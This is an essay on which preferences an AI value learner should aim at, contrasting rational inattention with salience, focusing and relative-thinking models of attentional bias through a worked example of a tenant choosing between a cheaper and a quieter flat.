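# Rational inattention or attentional bias: which preferences should a value learner aim at?

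## The choice of target and an example

Value learning means inferring what a person or group wants from choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. A news app does a simple version when it infers a reader's tastes from clicks. Developers do a larger one when they train a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In both cases, someone has to choose the target, which is the set of preferences the system should recover and serve. This is hard because people give most weight to whatever they are attending to when they choose, so the preferences inferred from their choices can differ from the ones they would express if they paid closer attention.

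Most current methods pass over the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one to people's comparisons of outputs. Both, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, treat a person as approximately maximising a reward. The usual formula gives the probability of a choice c as

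P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β says how reliably the person picks the better option, from pure chance at zero to perfect choice as β grows without limit. The formula allows for slips, but only for slips with no particular direction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that what people choose shows what they prefer.

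The approach predicted choices well in a recent experiment. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 more similar choices. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, while an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. Seeing just two choices was enough for an agent to match the one that saw the instructions. But the experiment measured success by agreement with the person's later choices, whatever produced them. Some subjects showed Allais-type reversals, in which a preference between two gambles flips when, for instance, the chances of winning each shrink by the same factor. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out such reversals. An agent that predicts them gets full credit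 whether or not the subject would stand by them on reflection.

The gap between predicting choices and learning values can be much wider than that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still miss what the person values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) states the general difficulty that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. Attention is an unusually clear case of this difficulty because one can write down exactly where it enters a choice.

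### A model with attention weights

Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, sets out a simple model that does this. The perceived value u of an option is a sum over all the considerations k that bear on it:

u = Σₖ vₖ [θₖ · âₖ + (1 − θₖ) · āₖ]

- vₖ is the person's valuation of the consideration: how much one unit of it is worth to them. It stays the same from one situation to the next.
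- âₖ is the level of it that the person believes the option has, which may differ from the true level.
- θₖ is the attention weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the consideration enters this particular choice, whatever its importance to the person.
- āₖ is the default value, which the person implicitly fills in to the extent that they do not attend.

When every weight is 1 and every belief is correct, this reduces to the textbook sum of each thing's amount times its value.

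The attention weight measures how much something influences the decision, which can differ from where a person looks. In Conlon's example, a pedestrian who adjusts their step to an uneven pavement without ever thinking about it is, by this definition, attending to the unevenness. A person can also look at something without being much influenced by it, like the bored student Gabaix (2017) mentions in *Behavioral Inattention*, who looks at an 80-minute lecture and learns very little.

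Gabaix's survey uses the same blend of true level and default to describe many behaviours, from neglecting sales taxes to overlooking the last digits of a used car's mileage. The default is whatever comes to mind without thinking. It is usually the average the person expects, but it can be cruder, as when a price of $10.85 registers as $10. Conlon's experiment with 590 participants points to a lower default. Reminders about a random feature of an option raised demand for that option by about two percentage points, even though the reminders were neutral news on average and most participants already knew the facts. If people had been filling in the average for whatever they overlooked, the reminders should have made no difference overall. The rise suggests that people treat an overlooked feature as zero, or at least as below its average.

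### One lease, three explanations

A tenant is choosing between two flats. Flat A saves 1,000 euros over the lease. Flat B is in fact quieter, which is worth 1,500 euros to this tenant. The flats are otherwise alike, so B is better by 500 euros when price and quiet both get full weight, but the tenant picks A.

To put this into the model, let the level of quiet be 1 if B is quieter than A and 0 if there is no difference, so v is 1,500. The tenant gives the money full attention, and the default for quiet is zero. The tenant then takes A whenever quiet counts for less than 1,000 in the decision, which can happen in several ways.

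Perhaps the tenant did not check. They thought there was only a 20% chance that the flats differed in noise (any difference would have favoured B), so they valued B's possible advantage in quiet at 0.2 × 1,500 = 300. An evening visit would have shown whether B was quieter. It had a one in five chance of moving the tenant to B, for a gain of 500, so its expected gain was 0.2 × 500 = 100. This was less than the value of the time and effort the visit would have taken, which was 150. Staying at home was therefore reasonable, even though the tenant ended up in the worse flat. The theory of rational inattention, in which people choose what to notice by weighing the benefit of information against the time and effort of getting it, starts from calculations like this.

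Or the tenant knew that B was quieter, but the listing for A had striking photographs, and with those in mind the tenant gave quiet a weight of only 0.4, so it counted for 600. Salience models describe how vivid features draw weight away from dull ones. A weight of 0.4 is close to the average of 0.44 across the eleven estimates that Gabaix had collected by 2018, which ranged from 0 to 0.82. The choice also depends on the default, which is the level the tenant assumes for the part of quiet they overlooked. With a default of 0.2, quiet would have counted for 780 and the tenant would still have chosen A. With a default of 0.5, it would have counted for 1,050 and the tenant would have taken B despite the photographs.

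Alternatively, the tenant may have a settled policy of not counting noise. They have noticed everything relevant, including that B is quieter, and would value the quiet at 1,500 if they counted it. For example, they may once have turned down several good flats over traffic noise and resolved never to choose a home that way again.

| Explanation | Believed level of quiet | Attention weight | What quiet counts for (euros) |
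|---|---|---|---|
| Did not check | 0.2 | 1 | 300 |
| Striking photographs | 1 | 0.4 | 600 |
| Settled policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that takes choices at face value in effect sets the belief and the attention weight to 1 and attributes everything else to preference. Because the tenant passed up quiet to save 1,000 euros, the learner concludes that quiet is worth at most 1,000 to them. It concludes this in all three cases, and each time the figure is at least 500 euros below what quiet is worth to the tenant. Conlon proves more generally that how strongly people respond to one feature relative to another depends on preference times belief times attention, and that choices alone reveal only the product. A weak response may reflect indifference, ignorance or a failure to notice. Adding random error to the learner's model of the tenant does not help much, because none of these tenants erred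 at random. If the learner watched any of them choose ten more leases on the same terms, it would only become surer that quiet does not matter to them.

### Lacking a fact and underweighting it

People usually use "inattention" for both tenants, but the one who did not check lacks a fact, while the one with the photographs has the fact and gives it too little weight. Gabaix makes much the same distinction between gathering information and processing it. The algebra alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, since the unchecked flat comes out at 300 whether we write a believed level of 0.2 at full weight or a weight of zero with a default of 0.2. We can tell the tenants apart by the answer each would have given if asked which flat was quieter.

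In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) asked whether shoppers who ignore sales tax don't know about it, or know and go by the shelf price anyway. At a Californian supermarket that adds a 7.375% sales tax at the till, they put up tags showing the tax-inclusive price of about 750 products for three weeks. Sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to comparison goods, nearly as much as they would have after a price rise of the same size. When the economists surveyed grocery shoppers, the median respondent got the tax status of 7 out of 8 products right, so the tags had mostly given shoppers information they already had. Chetty and colleagues concede that new tags might put shoppers off for other reasons, but their data on beer also suggest that people respond less to tax left out of the posted price. A rise in excise tax, which the posted price includes, cut beer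 consumption by an order of magnitude more than a similar rise in sales tax.

Conlon's experiment shows this more clearly because the true values were known. Coins and coloured boxes added practically the same range of sums to a participant's pay. Yet participants who received no reminders responded to the boxes at only 53% of the rate for coins. Someone who took their choices at face value would conclude that they cared about boxes roughly half as much. Results were very similar among the 74% who could correctly state what every coin and box was worth.

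Telling a tenant about the noise and watching what they do is a weaker diagnostic test than it looks, because a change of mind could come from a new belief or from fresh attention to an old one. In Conlon's experiment, reminders raised responsiveness to the feature they described by 69%, and by 77% among people who already knew its value. Only someone who knew what the tenant believed beforehand could tell which explanation was right.

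House prices near airports have this ambiguity. Kuminoff and Mandia (2025), in *Valuing Noise Pollution*, used an unannounced overnight change of flight paths at Phoenix and found that each extra decibel above 55 lowered property values by 1.2%. Near Raleigh-Durham airport, sellers began to disclose the noise to buyers, and the worst-affected houses lost 2.9% of their value, although the noise had not changed and the information was already public. Pope (2008), in *Buyer information and the hedonic*, treats this as a case of buyers who were not fully informed or had not adequately considered the information available to them. Kuminoff and Mandia describe the same disclosure as raising the salience of existing noise. Without a record of what the buyers knew, both readings fit. On either reading, a learner that saw only the sales before disclosure would have underestimated how much buyers valued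 quiet.

Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, find that most of the highly cited studies of consumers who fail to use available information either presume a single mechanism or lump several together. They distinguish frictions, such as search costs and rational inattention, from mental gaps, such as wrong priors or failing to think of relevant features. This division differs slightly from the one between lacking information and underweighting it. The tenant who skipped the visit lacked a fact because of a friction, but a tenant who was wrongly sure that the two flats were equally quiet would lack the same fact because of a mental gap.

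The tenant with the policy fits neither description. That tenant isn't missing any facts, and we can call a weight of zero "too little" only if we already assume that noise should have counted.

### Three candidate targets

Attended preferences are those that a person's choices express when each consideration counts only as much as the person attends to it. A learner that aims at them tries to choose as the person would, including when photographs affect what the person attends to. Ellis and Huang's match rate in effect measures success at this target, since it uses the subject's own later choices as the correct answers.

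Full-attention preferences are the ones a person would express if they attended to every relevant consideration. Chetty and colleagues use a similar standard to assess welfare. They assume that people choose well when the full price is clearly visible, and they use those choices to judge what happens when it is not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also come close to this standard where they favour linking preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Full-attention preferences are one kind of what philosophers call idealised preferences, which are what a person would want under improved conditions.

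The remaining candidate is a set of preferences that includes the person's own policy about what to consider. A learner with this target would keep a low weight if the person had settled on it, and discard it if it had merely happened to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people act for reasons, and that on some accounts these include acts of will, such as an intention to pursue a particular career. A resolution to ignore noise when choosing a home looks like such a reason.

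We can't tell from the size of a weight which target suits it. Gabaix draws a parallel with present bias, where a person shrinks the value of everything after today by some factor. The person's behaviour is the same whether the factor is a misperception or the person is better described as several selves with competing claims. The natural standard in the first case is the person's preferences without the factor, but the standard is much less clear in the second.

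Suppose the tenant, at the end of the lease, asks an AI assistant to pick the next flat. The assistant has noise readings for every street, and the quieter of two flats costs 1,200 euros more. Suppose first that the photographs swayed the tenant and that the new listings will sway them as much. An assistant that aims at attended preferences then values quiet at 600 euros and picks the cheaper flat. One that aims at full-attention preferences values quiet at 1,500 euros and picks the quieter flat. An assistant whose target respects policies also picks the quieter flat, because this tenant never decided to ignore noise. If the tenant did decide to ignore noise, an assistant that aims at full-attention preferences still picks the quieter flat, at least on the plainest reading of "relevant", while the other two targets lead to the cheaper one.

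For the tenant who did not check, the disagreement is about the lease already signed. A looked 700 euros better based on what the tenant had in view, but B was in fact 500 euros better. A visit would have cost 150 euros, so the tenant is 350 euros worse off than if they had gone to look. Over many such choices, though, not looking would save them 50 euros each time on average.

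## Rational inattention as a response to the cost of information

Economists described this kind of sensible ignorance well before it was called rational inattention. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces it to George Stigler's 1961 model, in which shoppers pay for every price they uncover and so stop before they have seen them all. Christopher Sims instead focused on people's limited ability to process information. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, supposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, much as a modem passes only so many bits per second. He proposed this limit to explain why people respond slowly and unevenly to economic news that anyone can read.

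### The price of an answer

In the version that most economists now use, a person must pick an action a without knowing the state of the world ω, meaning the facts that decide how well each action turns out. Before choosing, they may find out about ω in any way they like, in as much or as little detail as they like, and with more or less risk of error. All of this comes down to a rule π(a|ω), the probability of each action in each state. The person picks the rule that makes

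E[u(a, ω)] − κ · I(ω; a)

as large as possible. The first term is the expected payoff. In the second, κ is the price of a unit of information and I(ω; a) is the mutual information between state and action, so the product is the attention cost.

Mutual information measures how much somebody could learn about the state by watching what the person does. It is zero if the tenant takes flat A however noisy it is, because their choice then reveals nothing about the noise. If they always take the better flat, their choice reveals which one is better. Mutual information is calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is sure of the state and highest for someone who thinks every state equally likely. It equals the entropy before the person looks minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. In bits, this is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person has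 to ask if they choose their questions well. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) justify the cost on the grounds that if every question costs the same, the total cost is proportional to the expected fall in entropy.

The cost depends on the action and not on everything the person has learned, because someone who attends optimally never uses attention to tell apart two situations in which they would do the same thing. The tenant only needs to find out which flat to take, so learning the exact decibel figure would be a waste.

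*Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) treats κ as an opportunity cost, because a person has one stock of attention and whatever they use on flats is unavailable for anything else. Sims warns that other information costs behave differently. One is the cost of what he calls wiring, such as a subscription or an internet connection, which brings information as far as the person's desk. Another is the cost of investigation. The head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two kinds of packaging, or step outside to see if it is raining. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each of these would yield exactly one bit, but nobody would expect them to cost the same. The tenant's evening visit is such an investigation, since it can't be divided and costs 150 euros.

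### The logit solution

Matějka and McKay proved that the best rule always has the same shape:

π(a|ω) = p(a) · exp(u(a, ω)/κ) / Σ_b p(b) · exp(u(b, ω)/κ)

Here p(a) is the baseline probability that the person takes action a, averaged over all states. It depends on their prior beliefs and on κ, but not on the actual state. The exponential shifts the baseline toward actions that are better in the actual state, and the shift is stronger when κ is smaller. As κ approaches zero, the person always finds the best action. When κ is very large, they take whichever action looked best under their prior beliefs.

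Suppose there are two equally likely states, each with a different right action. The right action yields 1 and the wrong one yields 0. Both baselines are then one half, and the probability of choosing the right action is exp(1/κ) / (exp(1/κ) + 1), which is 73% at κ = 1 and 88% at κ = 0.5.

We can check that the person should stop there. An extra percentage point of accuracy is always worth 0.01. It costs about 0.01 × κ × ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the accuracy already reached. This cost grows without limit as q approaches 1, and at κ = 1 it equals the benefit when q is about 73%. Reaching certainty would cost 0.69 and leave the person with 0.31, less than the 0.5 they would get on average by tossing a coin.

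| Price κ | Payoff for the right action | Accuracy | Information acquired (bits) | Expected payoff after attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 1.43 |

Doubling the stakes has the same effect on behaviour as halving κ, the unit cost of information, because only the ratio u/κ enters the formula. This depends on the person being able to process more information. Sims's 2003 model had a fixed capacity, so the person in the first row would stay at 73% however much was at stake. Matějka and McKay prefer a unit cost because it lets people concentrate harder when more depends on the outcome.

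When the options look alike beforehand, their baselines are equal and cancel, so choice probabilities are proportional to exp(u/κ). Most reward learning already uses this formula, with β = 1/κ. A low β, which looks like carelessness, could therefore equally mean that information is hard to acquire. In the rational inattention version, however, the exponent contains the true payoff in the actual state, even though the person never fully learns what that state is.

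The exact shape comes from the Shannon cost, which is proportional to mutual information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other information costs lead to other standard models of noisy choice. The Shannon cost is sometimes plainly wrong, because it ignores how similar two states are. It implies that telling 49 balls of one colour from 51 is as easy as telling 10 from 90, but the first is harder for anyone who has to look at the balls. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, point out that the Shannon cost would fit better if the person could ask somebody knowledgeable which colour was more common, since either case would then take one question. By that reasoning, the model fits a person with a good assistant to ask better than a person who has to count.

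### Options that look different at the outset

If the options look different beforehand, the baseline works like a bonus of κ · ln p(a) added to each option's payoff. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant whose quality is half a unit above or below that of the alternative. If the employer expects applicants from some group to be better by 0.35 on average, the employer acts as if each of them were worth 0.5 more than their actual quality. If the expected advantage exceeds about 0.4, the employer accepts them without reading the application. Someone who watched the hiring and knew every applicant's true quality could easily mistake the bonus for a preference for the group.

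The person may also drop an option from consideration. If p(a) is zero, the formula gives that option zero probability in every state, however good it turns out to be. The tenant would drop flat B if certainty about the noise cost more than about 159 euros. The visit costs slightly less, at 150 euros, so if the tenant could have bought partial information at the same rate, they should have made a small enquiry. It would have led them to choose B about one time in ten when B is quieter, and left them about 30 cents better off on average.

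In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller can take a train that is always worth 0.5 or one of two buses, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). A traveller who knows that exactly one bus is fast doesn't need the train and studies only which bus to take. But when information is costly enough, the traveller also ignores the train when both buses might be slow, even though the train would be the best choice if they were.

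Under rational inattention, adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Suppose someone who is nearly sure of the state takes a safe action without checking. They are then offered a gamble that pays a lot in the likely state and loses as much in the unlikely one, so it becomes worth finding out which state they are in. If it is the unlikely one, they may take a third action that was always available but that they had never chosen, even though its payoff has not changed. Matějka and McKay prove that this cannot happen in any random utility model. These models, which include the plain logit, assume that people maximise a payoff plus random noise. A learner that fits such a model to this person would have to conclude that their tastes had changed.

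### Where attention weights come from

In the first version of the flat example, the attention weights were simply given. For choices on a continuous scale, one can derive them. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager who sets a price in response to a market condition x, which varies around its average with variance σ². The ideal price moves by a for every unit of x, and the manager loses r times the square of any gap between the actual price and the ideal one. If x follows a bell curve, the best policy is to respond to it with weight

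ξ = max(0, 1 − κ / (2 r a² σ²))

and to fill in the expected average for the rest. This is the same blend of truth and default as before, with ξ as the attention weight. The weight goes up with the stakes r, with the importance a and with the uncertainty σ². Below a certain level of all these it is exactly zero.

Inattention does tell us something about values. Because a appears in the formula, people who attend optimally tend to neglect what matters less to them, but their responses also exaggerate the difference in importance. If one consideration is twice as important as another (a = 2 and a = 1) and κ/(2rσ²) is 0.5, the weights are 0.875 and 0.5, so the manager's average responses are 1.75 and 0.5. Judged by those responses, the first consideration would seem three and a half times as important as the second.

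But the formula also includes σ², so a person can neglect something vital because it hardly ever varies. Few people viewing a flat check for a working fire exit. They would care enormously if the flat lacked one, but nearly every flat they see has one.

The default in this model is the average the person expects, whereas Conlon's experiment with reminders pointed to a lower one.

### Caplin and Dean's conditions

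A high attention cost cannot explain every mistake, even though nobody can observe κ directly. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which mistakes it cannot explain, without assuming a Shannon cost or any other particular cost function.

Their test needs more than a list of what people chose. In Caplin's example, someone picks an orange when an apple is also on offer, and the meaning of that choice depends on whether they noticed the apple. The analyst therefore records how often the person takes each action in each actual state. An experimenter can collect this data, but a shop usually can't. Given these frequencies and the payoffs, there is some information cost that makes the behaviour optimal if and only if two conditions hold.

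One condition, called no improving action switches, is that the person could not have done better on average by replacing a given action with the same alternative every time they took it. Suppose B was quieter in 80% of the cases where tenants took flat A. B's quiet was then worth 0.8 × 1,500 = 1,200 euros to them on average, more than the 1,000 they saved by taking A. They would have gained by taking B whenever they were inclined to take A. This would have required no new information, so no cost of learning can explain why they didn't do it. The tenant with the striking photographs also violates the condition, by taking A despite being certain that B was quieter.

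The other condition, no improving attention cycles, compares different decisions. Suppose a person faces the two-state problem twice, once for a payoff of 1 and once for a payoff of 2, and is right 88% of the time in the small problem but only 73% of the time in the large one. Their expected payoffs add up to 0.88 + 1.46 = 2.34. If they had swapped their ways of attending between the two problems, the total would have been 0.73 + 1.76 = 2.49. The total attention cost would have been the same, so it can't justify the original assignment. With more than two decisions, the condition requires that moving the ways of attending around any cycle of decisions doesn't raise the total expected payoff.

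These conditions are fairly permissive. A person can satisfy both while being wrong a quarter of the time or ignoring an option completely. Testing them also requires the analyst to know something about the payoffs. The tenants in the 80% example would pass if quiet were worth less than 1,250 euros to them, and a person who was indifferent between all outcomes would pass whatever they did. Laboratory tests, described in later sections, avoid this problem by paying participants in money. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) instead search for utilities that would make viewers' behaviour pass.

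### Knowing what to ignore

To choose attention optimally, a person seems to need to know already what they are about to ignore. The tenant could reject the visit only by putting the chance of a difference at 20% and the value of quiet at 1,500 euros. Estimating those figures also takes attention, which the tenant would have to ration by another calculation, and so on without end. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people needn't calculate each time. They can think a strategy through once and reuse it, learn it gradually, or inherit it through evolution. Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, similarly supposes that perception is as accurate on average as it can be in the environment it has adapted to. An experienced driver knows where to look for road signs, but probably won't look at all the right things if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.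 Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that the theory fits new, quick, one-off decisions less well. I think their reply succeeds for habits, but a habit suits the conditions in which the person acquired it. Most people rent only a few flats in their lives, so a rule such as "don't bother with evening visits" may rest on a poor guess about how often flats differ in noise. It may also date from a time when looking was harder.

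### When a machine can look cheaply

The theory separates what a person values from what it costs them to get information. Caplin notes that all the standard models of costly information share this assumption. In the tenant's case, the 1,500 euros for quiet are part of the payoff, and the 150 euros for the visit are part of the cost of information. The cost of the visit made it reasonable to stay at home, but it didn't reduce how much the tenant values quiet. A learner would therefore be wrong to infer from the lease that the tenant cares little about quiet.

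This matters when someone else can get the information. Suppose an assistant can look up noise readings for both streets for 1 euro. The expected gain from knowing is still 100 euros, so the assistant should look. Four times out of five it will find no difference, and the tenant will take A as before. Here it finds that B is quieter, and B is better by 500 euros. If the assistant instead copied the tenant's choice, it would be following a decision that was right when looking cost 150 euros, although it can look for 1. Rational inattention justifies a strategy only at a given price, and when the price falls, it becomes rational to look more. So the best defence of the tenant's behaviour gives the assistant no reason to imitate it.

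The same holds for people who rate the outputs of AI systems. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. With equal baselines, a value difference of 1 at κ = 1 and a value difference of 10 at κ = 10 both produce a 73% majority for the better answer. In the second case, the raters are overlooking something important, such as a subtle error that would take an hour to find. Xing concludes that tools for assisting human overseers are useful to the extent that they increase attention to the comparisons that matter.

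The argument for delegation assumes, however, that the assistant knows quiet is worth 1,500 euros to the tenant. If it had taken the earlier lease at face value, it would have inferred a value of 1,000 euros at most. No noise reading could then make it rank B above A, so the check would seem pointless even if it were free. It would go on neglecting noise for as long as it worked for the tenant, believing it was doing what the tenant wanted. To avoid that, it needs other evidence of what quiet is worth to the tenant, such as the tenant's own statement or choices the tenant made when the noise was obvious.

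The assistant also has to decide what to ignore, even if each check costs only 1 euro. There are thousands of facts about any flat, from the broadband speed to the landlord's record in court, and the assistant could easily spend more on checking them than the lease is worth. Its threshold can be much lower than the tenant's, so that it skips only checks whose expected gain is below 1 euro, but it still needs a fair idea of what the tenant values to work out which those are.

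### Reading and trusting the result

If the assistant reports what it found and leaves the choice to the tenant, part of the old information cost remains, because the tenant still has to interpret the report. Sims observes that people with limited capacity to process information will act as if they saw the state of the economy with error, even when a public authority announces it exactly. Caplin similarly argues that when businesses and governments try to steer attention, people still have to interpret the resulting information themselves. In Sims's terms, the assistant has reduced the cost of wiring and investigation, which was never the main cost for most individuals, at least where the information was already public.

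Suppose the assistant's report is equally reliable whether or not the flats differ. Many reports of a difference will be false alarms unless the assistant is very accurate, because the chance of a difference was only 20%. The tenant should move to B because of a report only if the assistant is right more than 89% of the time. At 95%, the report is worth 55 euros to the tenant, compared with 100 for a perfect one. If reading it and deciding whether to believe it would take more than 55 euros' worth of effort, the tenant is better off not reading it. The tenant could spread the effort of testing the assistant over many decisions, which is how people come to rely on a doctor or a mechanic.

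The model also implies that the ideal report for the tenant is "take B", since a person who attends optimally attends only to information that changes their action. Anything more would take effort to read without changing the choice. But a tenant who gets only this advice cannot see that the assistant has valued quiet at 1,500 euros on their behalf, and so cannot object if the figure is wrong. A sensible compromise might be a short recommendation that states the one or two valuations it depends on, with the other details available on request.

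If the assistant chooses the flat, the tenant has no reading to do. Sims wrote in 2006 that a fibre-optic cable could not replace the human decisions that link prices and incomes to actions. An AI agent can now make many of those decisions, but the tenant then has to trust the assistant's understanding of their values as well as its noise readings.

### Working out one's own tastes

That picture may be incomplete because the tenant's own picture is incomplete. Woodford treats the process of valuing an option as itself limited in capacity, and Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that the theory could describe directed thinking, where people draw information from their own minds. In that case, the unknown state ω includes facts about the tenant that no sensor on the street can measure.

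Suppose the assistant has established that B is quieter, but the tenant has never lived on a quiet street and thinks the quiet is equally likely to be worth 600 or 2,400 euros to them. The average is 1,500, so B is still the better choice by 500 euros on average. But if the true figure is 600, A is better by 400, so learning the figure before choosing would be worth 0.5 × 400 = 200 euros on average. That is twice what the noise readings were worth in the original example. The assistant can help, for instance by arranging a trial night in B or reporting how similar tenants felt after a year, but the tenant still has to spend the night there or think about whether those people are really similar. The assistant hardly reduces that effort, so it changes much less for choices that depend mainly on taste than for choices that depend on facts.

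### When the person would rather nobody looked

In the standard model, information can only help, apart from what it costs. Caplin explicitly assumes that people value information only because it improves their decisions. Some people don't fit this assumption. In *Attention and Information Theoretic Data Engineering*, Caplin also describes a model of wishful thinking, in which people get utility from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. A tenant who has lived happily on a street they believe to be quiet might pay 120 euros to avoid having that belief checked. A free check with an expected gain of 100 euros would then leave the tenant worse off.

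The assistant would not gain much by checking in secret and acting on the result. If it moves the tenant to B, the move reveals the answer, in the sense that mutual information measures. Some people also object to the search itself. Someone may not want their assistant to go through a new flatmate's old court records, whatever they contain, and would be angrier to discover that it had done so secretly.

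The tenant may not search because they find it tedious or because they would rather not know, and their failure to search does not show which. Only people who find searching tedious would welcome an assistant that searches on their behalf. The assistant can usually find out which reason applies by asking "Shall I check the noise?", which takes a moment of the tenant's attention.

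## Attentional bias and the models that describe it

The tenant who saw the striking photographs already knew that flat B was quieter, so an information cost can't explain why they took flat A. Something other than the value of information must have determined how much weight they gave to quiet. Economists have proposed several rules for how such weights are set, and these rules sometimes predict errors in opposite directions.

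### Salience

Psychologists distinguish top-down attention, which people direct at whatever serves their goals, from bottom-up attention, which people give involuntarily to things that stand out. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) gives the example of someone who notices a red jacket among black tuxedos while reaching for a drink at a cocktail party. This reflex is useful for noticing a barking dog, but it can also distract people from their goals. Things attract bottom-up attention when they contrast with their surroundings, are surprising, or are prominent, meaning that they are easy to see or come easily to mind. The photographs in the listing are prominent in this sense.

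There is an exact rule for contrast in an earlier paper by the same economists, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), *Salience and Consumer Choice*. Each option has a quality and a price, both measured in money, and an unbiased person values it at quality minus price. How much an attribute stands out depends on its level a in that option and its average level ā across the options on offer. One formula they use is

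σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

An attribute stands out more the further its value is from the average, but a given gap stands out less when both the value and the average are large. The attribute that stands out more (the one with the higher σ) gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion. As δ approaches 0, the person comes to consider only the attribute that stands out more.

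By this rule, a low rent can have the same effect as the photographs. Suppose flat A costs 10,000 euros over the lease and flat B, which is quieter, costs 11,000. Living in A is worth 18,000 to the tenant and living in B is worth 19,500. For flat B, σ is 0.023 for price and 0.020 for quality, so price stands out, as it does for A. If δ is 0.4, the tenant counts B's extra 1,500 euros of quality as only 600 against the 1,000 euros saved by choosing A, and takes A. If both rents rise by 5,000 euros, B still costs 1,000 more, but σ for its price falls to 0.016, so quality stands out. The tenant now counts the quiet in full and the saving as only 400 euros, and takes B. A learner that took both choices at face value would conclude that the quiet is worth at most 1,000 euros and at least 1,000 euros, so it would settle on exactly 1,000, although the quiet is worth 1,500 to the tenant.

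Adding a third flat can have a similar effect. Suppose the rents are the original ones, but the list also includes flat C, which is identical to B but costs 1,000 euros more. The average price is now 11,000, so B's price no longer stands out, while its quality still does. The tenant switches to B. The tenant would never take C, so adding it can't make any information more valuable. Rational inattention could therefore produce this switch only if the tenant learned something about the other flats from C's presence.

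A truthful reminder may not fix the problem. Bordalo and colleagues describe a salesman who correctly tells a customer that smartphones can break, then sells the customer overpriced insurance. The warning makes that risk stand out, so the customer gives it too much weight. Similarly, a tenant who has just heard a warning about traffic may overpay for quiet, so their choice after the warning may not reveal their full-attention preferences.

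### Focusing and relative thinking

Two other models make the weight on a consideration depend on its range, the difference in utility between the best and the worst available option on that consideration. In the focusing model of Kőszegi and Szeidl, *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, a person maximises

Σₖ g(Δₖ) · uₖ

where uₖ is the utility an option gives on consideration k, Δₖ is the range, and g rises with the range. The idea is that big differences attract attention. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use the same sum with a weight w(Δₖ) that falls as the range grows. Their idea is that a fixed difference feels smaller next to a large one. Paying extra for a convenient flight hurts more when fares run from $400 to $450 than when they run from $200 to $800. They also assume that w(Δ) · Δ rises with Δ, so a person who must give up either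 the whole of a large range or the whole of a small one still cares more about the large one.

If A and B are the only flats, both models predict that the tenant takes B, which is the right choice. Now suppose the list also includes a larger flat that is as noisy as A and costs 3,000 euros more than B. The extra space isn't worth the money to this tenant. The range for money grows from 1,000 to 4,000 euros, while the range for quiet stays at 1,500. The table illustrates the two rules with square roots, g(Δ) = √Δ and w(Δ) = 1/√Δ, and shows how large a saving, in euros, the quiet would outweigh under each.

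| Flats on the list | Focusing | Relative thinking | What quiet is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,837 | 1,225 | 1,500 |
| A, B and the larger flat | 919 | 2,449 | 1,500 |

With the larger flat on the list, the focusing tenant wrongly takes A, while the relative thinker takes B and would do so even if it cost 2,400 euros more than A. The focusing tenant undervalues quiet and the relative thinker overvalues it, so a learner needs a different correction for each. If a learner infers from the longer list that a relative thinker acts as if quiet were worth 2,449 euros, correcting for relative thinking recovers the true value of 1,500. Correcting for focusing instead raises the estimate to about 2,900, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected figure.

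Focusing can also cause an error with only two flats if the benefits of one are spread out. Suppose A's 1,000 euros come as a single discount at signing, while B's quiet is worth 100 euros in each of 15 months. If the tenant treats each month as a separate consideration, then with the square-root rule the quiet counts for only 474 euros against the discount. Kőszegi and Szeidl use this to explain why someone skips today's exercise, which takes one large effort and brings many small benefits, but would gladly commit to exercising all year. They think the commitment is usually the better guide to the person's welfare, because its drawbacks and benefits are more evenly spread. It isn't always the better guide, though, because someone deciding months ahead whether to train for a marathon may focus too much on the race.

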